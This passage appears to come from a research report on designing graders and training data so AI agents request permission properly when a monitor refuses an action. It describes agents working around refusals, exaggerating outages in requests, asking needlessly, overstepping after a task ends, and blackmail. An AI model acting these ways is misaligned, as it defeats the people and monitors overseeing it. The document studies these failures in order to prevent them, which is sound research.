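The grader should count missing requests and needless requests separately. A request is missing if the agent failed to ask when an important action was blocked and no permitted alternative existed. A request is needless if it concerns something the agent could already do, something the principal had already decided, or something too trivial to bother anyone with. If the developer tracked only missing requests, an agent that always asks would look perfect despite making at least 550 needless ones. If the developer tracked only needless requests, an agent that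 never asks would look perfect despite 250 missing ones.

The grader should decide whether a request was needless by what the agent could have known when it asked, not by whether the reviewer approved it. If an agent loses points for every denial, it will ask only when it is sure of a "yes", which is when asking is least useful. If tasks are labelled in advance as warranting a request or not, the grader can apply this standard, and the developer can safely give the higher credit for an honest report after a warranted request. The request for the unlimited budget would earn nothing, because the task's label would mark it as needless.

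The grader also has to check whether the request is accurate and when the agent sent it. A request that exaggerates the outage should lose points even if the restore was legitimate. A request sent after the agent has already restored the database should count as a workaround. For both checks, the grader needs the simulated system's records, not the agent's account. Zhang and colleagues combine a language model that reads the whole run with ordinary programs that compare the final files with the original ones. They also let a run continue after the task is complete, since an agent can overstep then too.

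Finally, the developer should keep some kinds of refusal out of training and save them for testing. If the agent trains on databases and servers, the test could use payments or email, with a monitor that words its refusals differently. Kutasov and colleagues' results make this essential, because a high score on familiar cases may show only that the agent has learned those cases.

Researchers have tested several parts of this design, though mostly for other purposes.

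| Part of the design | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden routes both open | Zhang and colleagues, to measure agents but not to train them |
| A simulated person who can say no | Zhang and colleagues, with a person who always answers |
| Training material that explains reasons | Kutasov and colleagues, on fictional dilemmas |
| A dependable channel for requests | Gomez, on blackmail and without training |
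| Matched right and wrong refusals | None of these studies |
| Reviewers who don't answer | None of these studies |
| Separate scores for needless and missing requests | None of these studies |

A developer can run the 1,000 tasks as a test before training on any of them. If an agent failed to ask in 20% of the 250 tasks that call for a request, the true rate would probably be within about five percentage points of that. The same runs would show whether agents work around wrong refusals more often than right ones. If they don't, a more accurate monitor would reduce workarounds only by refusing less often, and the developer would still have to train the agent to respect the remaining refusals.
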